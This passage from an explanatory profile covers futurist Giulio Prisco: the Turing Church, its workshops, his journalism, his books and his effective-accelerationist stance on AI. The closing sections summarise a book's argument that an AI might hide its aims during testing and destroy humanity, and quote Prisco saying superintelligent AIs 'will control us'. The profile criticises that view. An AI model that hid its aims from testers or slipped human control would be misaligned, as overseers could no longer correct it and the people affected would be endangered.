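Nobody had to accept any of this to join. Prisco described the Turing Church as a "meta-religion, without central doctrine", a loose set of ideas and hopes that members of other groups could share. This was a sensible response to the Order's failure, because people who couldn't agree on a creed could still take part.

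### The Game of Life film

Prisco ended the talk with "CA Resurrection", a one-minute film he had made a couple of years earlier. CA stands for cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change according to fixed rules. He used the Game of Life, the best-known example, which the mathematician John Conway invented and *Scientific American* publicised in 1970.

Each square in the game is either on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, an "off" square with exactly three "on" neighbours turns on. An "on" square stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. These rules produce patterns called spaceships, which re-form a little further along every few steps and so travel across the grid.

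In the film, a spaceship flies into an area of randomly marked squares and falls apart. Prisco then copies the intact spaceship several times onto an empty grid, and the copies fly safely side by side until they reach the edge.

He and Bainbridge interpreted the film differently. For Prisco, the spaceship represented a person in a simulated world, and its copier represented the mind running the simulation, which copies the person before death and restores them somewhere friendlier. Bainbridge thought the film was about the difficulty of preserving something as large and complex as a human mind. In both readings, a person is a pattern that survives if someone copies it in time.

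The film makes this look easier than it is. A spaceship is just an arrangement of squares, and whoever runs the program can see them all. Nobody can read a brain like that. Copying also doesn't save the original spaceship, which still falls apart, and many people would deny that a copy of them was them.

Different arrangements in the Game of Life can lead to the same next arrangement, so the wreckage does not generally reveal what was there before. Someone has to make the copy before the destruction, as cryonics tries to do, or find a way to look into the past. Prisco has since become interested in automata that can run backwards without losing information. In late 2025 he published a small program for exploring them, described in Turing Church's *Cellular automata, downward causation, and libertarian determinism*.

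### The workshops

The Turing Church held its first workshop in Teleplace on 20 November 2010. Anyone with a teleXLR8 account could attend. The programme, which also appears in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Turing Church Online Workshop 1* (2010), set aside two hours for talks and two for discussion. The five speakers were Prisco, Goertzel, Cannon, Rothblatt and Mike Perry of the Society for Universal Immortalism.

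The main practical question was whether their groups needed an umbrella organisation. Prisco (2010) reported that the participants had discussed creating one, or asking an existing group or Humanity+ to fill the role, but he mentioned no decision. Some pointed out that all the groups were open to everyone, so people could just join them all, as Prisco more or less had.

A second workshop, on 11 December 2011, had thirteen speakers, including James Hughes and the physicist Frank Tipler. About thirty people dropped in, according to IEET's *Beyond the Soul* (2011). Hodak's talk a year earlier had drawn the same number, so the religious meetings were attracting about as many people as the technical ones.

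Prisco grew bolder about the religious side. In 2012 he published an article called "Yes, I am a believer", which David Wood, a London futurist, said provoked a "hornets' nest of online criticism". In *super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012), Wood explained that he respected Prisco and had invited him to speak in London that July.

More recently Prisco has moved away from presenting the Turing Church as a religion. In 2025 the founder of another space-centred religion, who goes by Cometan, criticised one of Prisco's books for lacking revelation, a coherent moral framework and a clear institutional identity. Prisco replied in his newsletter that the Turing Church was not an institution, a religion or a church, and that its name was "deliberately ambiguous". The book's subtitle includes the phrase "a new religion", so Cometan's confusion is understandable.

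### How did it look in 2019?

Bainbridge's profile best describes what the Turing Church had become by August 2019. The church's Facebook group, founded in 2011, had 860 members, who shared news and sometimes announced new religions of their own. Prisco edited the website with Cannon and Micah Redding, a Christian transhumanist, and the three ran the Facebook group with two others.

Bainbridge, a friend and collaborator of Prisco's, warned that most transhumanist organisations depend on one person or a very small team and may not outlive their leaders. Prisco's ideas were well documented, but in hundreds of videos and texts on platforms that could vanish at any time. One of these, the video site blip.tv, where Prisco had posted the recording of Sandberg's talk, had already closed in 2015. Bainbridge recommended proper archives, including physical records that could last for centuries.

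He also noted that transhumanism generally lacks the kind of personal support that clergy and therapists give, and he didn't know whether the Turing Church could develop it. This is a serious gap for a group whose founder started from grief. Someone who has just lost their mother may find some comfort in the thought that future engineers will bring her back, but a Facebook group and an occasional online talk offer little help in the meantime.

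## What has he written as a journalist and author, and what does he say about AI?

Prisco told the interviewer David Orban, in *Technological Optimism and e/acc*, that he has worked freelance since 2005. He was a consultant first and then a journalist. He has written mostly about cryptocurrency, space and AI, and has published three books.

### Bitcoin Magazine, Vice and SpaceNews

Most of his known articles are for Bitcoin Magazine, which covers cryptocurrencies (digital money that no central bank issues). The magazine's author page lists 373 posts by him. His early posts, from about spring 2015, include reports on a new digital currency institute at MIT and on Liberland, a self-declared microstate that planned its own currency. In the winter of 2017–18 he covered South Korea's moves to regulate Bitcoin trading and a bank analyst's forecast of a $10 trillion market. He also reported on two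 companies that planned to run a cryptocurrency from a satellite.

He had more freedom at Motherboard, the technology section of Vice. Vice's author page lists these articles:

- July 2017: a case for a "decentralized autonomous" space agency, so that everyone has the chance to explore the stars.
- September 2017: a proposal to put uploaded human minds aboard the interstellar mission that Stephen Hawking supported.
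- October 2017: a report on attempts to explain the EmDrive, a supposed engine that would push a spacecraft without expelling anything. (Later tests found no real thrust.)
- March 2018: a tribute to Hawking.
- April 2018: an article on why he wanted to preserve his own brain, about Nectome, a company developing a way to do it.

In the spring of 2026 Prisco told Max More, who started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, that he was not signed up for cryonics, as he had been in 2007, because he didn't have the money. He reports this in Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*.

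He has also written for SpaceNews, which calls him a science and technology writer.

### Mindplex and its link to SingularityNET

Mindplex (2024), an online magazine about the future, announced on 1 October that Prisco was joining as "Senior Editor". In his statement on the same page, he called himself "News Editor" and promised to report and comment on important science and technology news "of the 'WOW, awesome!' kind". "News Editor" fits his work better, since much of what he has written there is commentary on news and new books.

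According to the same announcement, he was "deeply involved with the IEEE community" before resigning. This is probably a mix-up, since the IEEE is an association of engineers and the body he is known to have resigned from is the IEET.

Mindplex belongs to what Prisco calls the "SingularityNET ecosystem". SingularityNET is Ben Goertzel's project to combine AI with blockchain, the shared record-keeping behind cryptocurrencies, and create an open market for AI services that no single company owns. Mindplex publishes work by professionals, guests and members of the SingularityNET community. It plans contests that reward the best user contributions with digital tokens called MPX.

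Prisco therefore covers AI for a magazine tied to people who are building it. That connection could bias his coverage, but the job probably didn't shape his opinions, because he had published most of them before he was hired. More likely, Mindplex hired him because he already agreed with its outlook. Its list of subjects even includes parapsychology, which he takes seriously.

He also hosts the current Mindplex podcast with Mihaela Ulieru of SingularityNET, and Goertzel produces it, according to Mindplex's *Contributors* page. The original podcast, presented by Goertzel, Lisa Rein and two robots, ended production in February 2025.

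His guests in the first half of 2026 were mostly friends or people he agreed with, among them More, Natasha Vita-More and Gregory Stock, the author of *Generation AI*. He at least chose to discuss his disagreements with Stock, according to his notes in *Turing Church podcast*. Stock had come to doubt that intelligence would spread far into space, because even a traveller moving at the speed of light forever would reach only about 2% of the universe. Prisco answered that a superintelligence might discover physics that allows faster travel. Failing that, AIs could fly slowly to a star and build receivers, and uploaded people could follow as signals at the speed of light. His second answer is better because it needs uploading to work but no new physics.

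### From a news item to life after death

Many of Prisco's articles begin with something in the news and end with a hope about the far future. One example is *Richard Dawkins reflects on AI consciousness* (Mindplex, 6 May 2026). Dawkins had written about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had told it that it was conscious even if it didn't know it.

Prisco summarises the essay and reports the reactions, which he admits were "overwhelmingly skeptical". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Dawkins of confusing intelligence with consciousness. An anonymous open letter argued that Claude called itself "pleased" or "sad" because its training had favoured answers that make people feel good.

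Prisco then says that he thinks Claude and other top models are conscious, though probably in a very different way from people. He can't prove that they aren't "zombies", the philosophers' word for beings that act like people but experience nothing, but he can't prove that his wife isn't one either. He sees important parallels between AI and human minds, so he reasons that if the AIs are zombies he might be one too, and he knows that he isn't.

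Nobody can prove that other people or language models have experiences, but the evidence is stronger for people. Other people have brains like Prisco's, which is a good reason to think they have experiences like his. A language model learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and might talk the same way whether or not it had any. At an online colloquium that Prisco opened in December 2025, the philosopher David Pearce argued that current AI designs cannot solve the "binding problem", the question of how separate processes combine into one experience.

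Dawkins had written that his Claude would die when he deleted the file of their conversation, and that the same reasoning showed human reincarnation to be nonsense. Prisco replied in the article that as long as the file exists, someone can start that Claude again, so the example "provides a model" for survival after death. This is clever, but it only works if somebody has saved a copy in time, as with his Game of Life film.

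### The newsletter and the first two books

Prisco publishes most regularly in his own newsletter, also called Turing Church. Reletter's *Turing Church*, a directory entry from mid-2026, lists 246 issues in about five years, or nearly one a week. They include essays, notes on his podcast, and invitations to online colloquia he helps run for Terasem. Paying subscribers see drafts of his books early.

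He publishes the books himself. *Tales of the Turing Church* first appeared in 2018, though he now lists it under 2020, presumably the date of a later edition. It starts from the view that "we know too much science to believe in traditional, revealed religions". He thinks people should rebuild religion in a form that science allows, because giving it up would mean losing its benefits.

In *Futurist Spaceflight Meditations* (2021), a more practical book, Prisco argues that humanity's most important task at present is to start expanding beyond Earth. He expects this to go more slowly than enthusiasts wish, so he thinks people will need an optimistic culture to keep them going through the setbacks. An Italian translation with a preface by Stefano Vaj followed in 2023.

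### *Irrational Mechanics*

The third book, from September 2024, is the most ambitious. Prisco explained its title in a draft introduction in *Book project* (2023). Isaac Newton used "rational mechanics" for the exact science of forces and motions, and Prisco believes that Newton's picture still limits what scientists can imagine. He likens the science that will replace it to the irrational numbers. Fractions such as 1/2 and 7/5 leave gaps on the number line, and irrational numbers such as the square root of 2 fill them. "Irrational mechanics" would similarly fill in the much larger part of reality that present science misses.

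He expects it to allow faster-than-light travel, time travel and the resurrection of the dead. If today's laws of physics forbid any of this, he says, "we'll write new and better laws of physics". He also expects a religion to grow out of it that promises people they will live again with those they love.

The attractive comparison with numbers provides little support for resurrection. Mathematicians could prove that no fraction is the square root of 2, so they knew that a number was missing and that its square had to be 2. Physics also has gaps, but no known gap suggests that resurrection is possible.

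Prisco partly accepts this. Announcing the book's publication in *Irrational mechanics*, Prisco (2024) called it "a narrative sketch", not a scientific theory, and compared it to the background to a science fiction story. But he also promised readers, without qualification, that they would live again after death. In the draft, he dismissed his critics as "boring, politically correct bureaucrats of science", which does not answer those who ask for evidence.

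The only substantial review known is by Cometan, also called Brandon Reece Taylorian. Taylorian (2025), in *Book Review*, praised the book's imagination and cosmic ambition and called it a "provocative, if incomplete" contribution to religious thinking about space. He also criticised its lack of revelation and its handling of ethics. The first criticism is odd, since Prisco set out to found a religion on science "instead of revelation". The second is fairer, because a religion normally includes guidance on how people should treat each other. Taylorian is also hardly a neutral judge, as he compared the book with his own religion, Astronism, and the Astronist Institution published the review.

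In 2026, though, a philosophy study group called Fire from the Future met several times to discuss the book with him.

### Is he an effective accelerationist?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that people should develop technology, especially AI, faster. Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing researcher who used the name Beff Jezos, started it online with another pseudonymous writer.

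Prisco adopted the e/acc label gradually. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he asked whether he should call himself an e/acc and answered "Perhaps I will", having looked for reasons not to and found none. The movement reminded him of the Extropians of the 1990s, and he wanted AI and space technology to develop "without too much regulation". In 2024 he wrote that he was "for e/acc", and by mid-2026 his author biography on the newsletter read "Futurist, cosmist, extropian, e/acc". He told More that he was meanwhile moving away from the word "transhumanist" and now preferred "Extropian".

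His fullest account is *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (2024), which he compiled from an interview and a talk. It explains the physics that the founders of e/acc appeal to. The second law of thermodynamics says that a closed system tends towards disorder. The physicist Jeremy England and others have suggested that pockets of order, such as living things, speed this up by consuming useful energy and giving off waste. Prisco compares the universe to a room that slowly gets untidy if left alone. In his analogy, the universe puts a messy teenager in the room to speed up the process.

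Supporters of e/acc conclude that a growing, intelligent civilisation follows "the will of the universe", and Prisco agrees. But even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen, not what people should do. For example, bodies tend to age and die, and Prisco has argued for decades that people should resist that.

He disagrees with the movement on one point. The philosopher Nick Land, one of its inspirations, describes technology and capitalism as an engine indifferent to human suffering. Prisco objects that people belong to the universe too, so their wishes are part of its will. He wants an e/acc "with a human face", but only "as far as possible", because he puts humanity's cosmic destiny first.

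He is less worried about the usual social objections. When asked about inequality, he replied that new consumer products start as luxuries and then become cheap, as mobile phones did. He answered a question about losing control of AI by saying that nobody will control machines millions of times more intelligent than humans, and that "if anything, they will control us."

### Should anyone slow AI down?

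Prisco opposed a pause in AI research before he started using the e/acc label. In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for such a pause. He refused to sign it and gave two reasons in Turing Church's *(podcast) A conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. He argued that if the "good guys" stopped, armies, corporations and criminals would carry on in secret. He also regarded AIs as humanity's "mind children in embryo" and believed people have a duty to help them grow up.

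He developed this in September 2025 in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky was on the Extropians list with him and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Prisco writes in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) that he prefers "the original Yudkowsky".

The book makes the strongest case against Prisco's position. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* explains that the book's writers studied how to make an advanced AI's actions fit human interests and concluded that nobody really knows how. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data and can't fully inspect the motives that result. A system might hide its aims during testing. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligence could destroy humanity without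 malice, by using up what people need to live. The book therefore calls for an international ban on building one, backed by military force if necessary.

Prisco concedes that nobody can solve the alignment problem and that human extinction is possible. His main answer is that a real superintelligence would have a wider range of values than people do, with room for compassion towards other beings. That might be true, but it's a hope, since nobody has encountered such a mind. People have broader interests than other animals and some compassion for them, yet they have driven many species to extinction.

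He also compares the danger to being shot by a stranger, which is possible but doesn't keep him at home. He acknowledges that a gunman doesn't kill everyone, but replies that one person with an engineered plague could, and that a superintelligence might help to stop such a person. This is a real benefit to weigh against the risk, but his argument doesn't show which is larger, and he doesn't estimate either.

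On practical grounds, Prisco argues that a ban on AI can't work. One brilliant person might make a breakthrough with a single graphics chip, he writes, and "if AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This is a good argument against a total ban but a weaker one against a slowdown. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal for a "verified slowdown", in which the United States and China would agree to let several companies move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Such a deal would mainly need to restrain the largest developers. Prisco is not known to have responded to this proposal.

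His argument about outlaws also fits badly with his view of control. If nobody can influence what a superintelligence wants, it shouldn't matter much whether good or bad people build it. He comes closest to an answer in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), where he places himself "in the hardline pro-AI camp" and argues that people can live peacefully with AIs only if they treat them as part of humanity. On this view, the builders would matter as parents do, because they affect how the relationship begins. He always says thank you and goodbye to his "AI friends" to get into the right frame of mind.

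In the same article, Prisco answers Yudkowsky's complaint that today's AIs are "black boxes" whose workings nobody understands by saying that people are black boxes too, and sometimes surprise each other horribly. That is true, but no single person has the power that Prisco expects a superintelligence to have.

Prisco's view rests on a different idea of what it would mean for humanity to survive. He doesn't want people to die suddenly, but he expects something smarter to replace them eventually and thinks of these successors as his grandchildren. He told Stock that in a few centuries "humanity" might mean the same thing as "artificial intelligence", and that he had made peace with this. He hopes the AIs will take people along, perhaps by including parts copied from human minds. Someone who shares that hope can see replacement by AI as a kind of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares don't see it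 that way, and neither would most people who want their human grandchildren to inherit the Earth.
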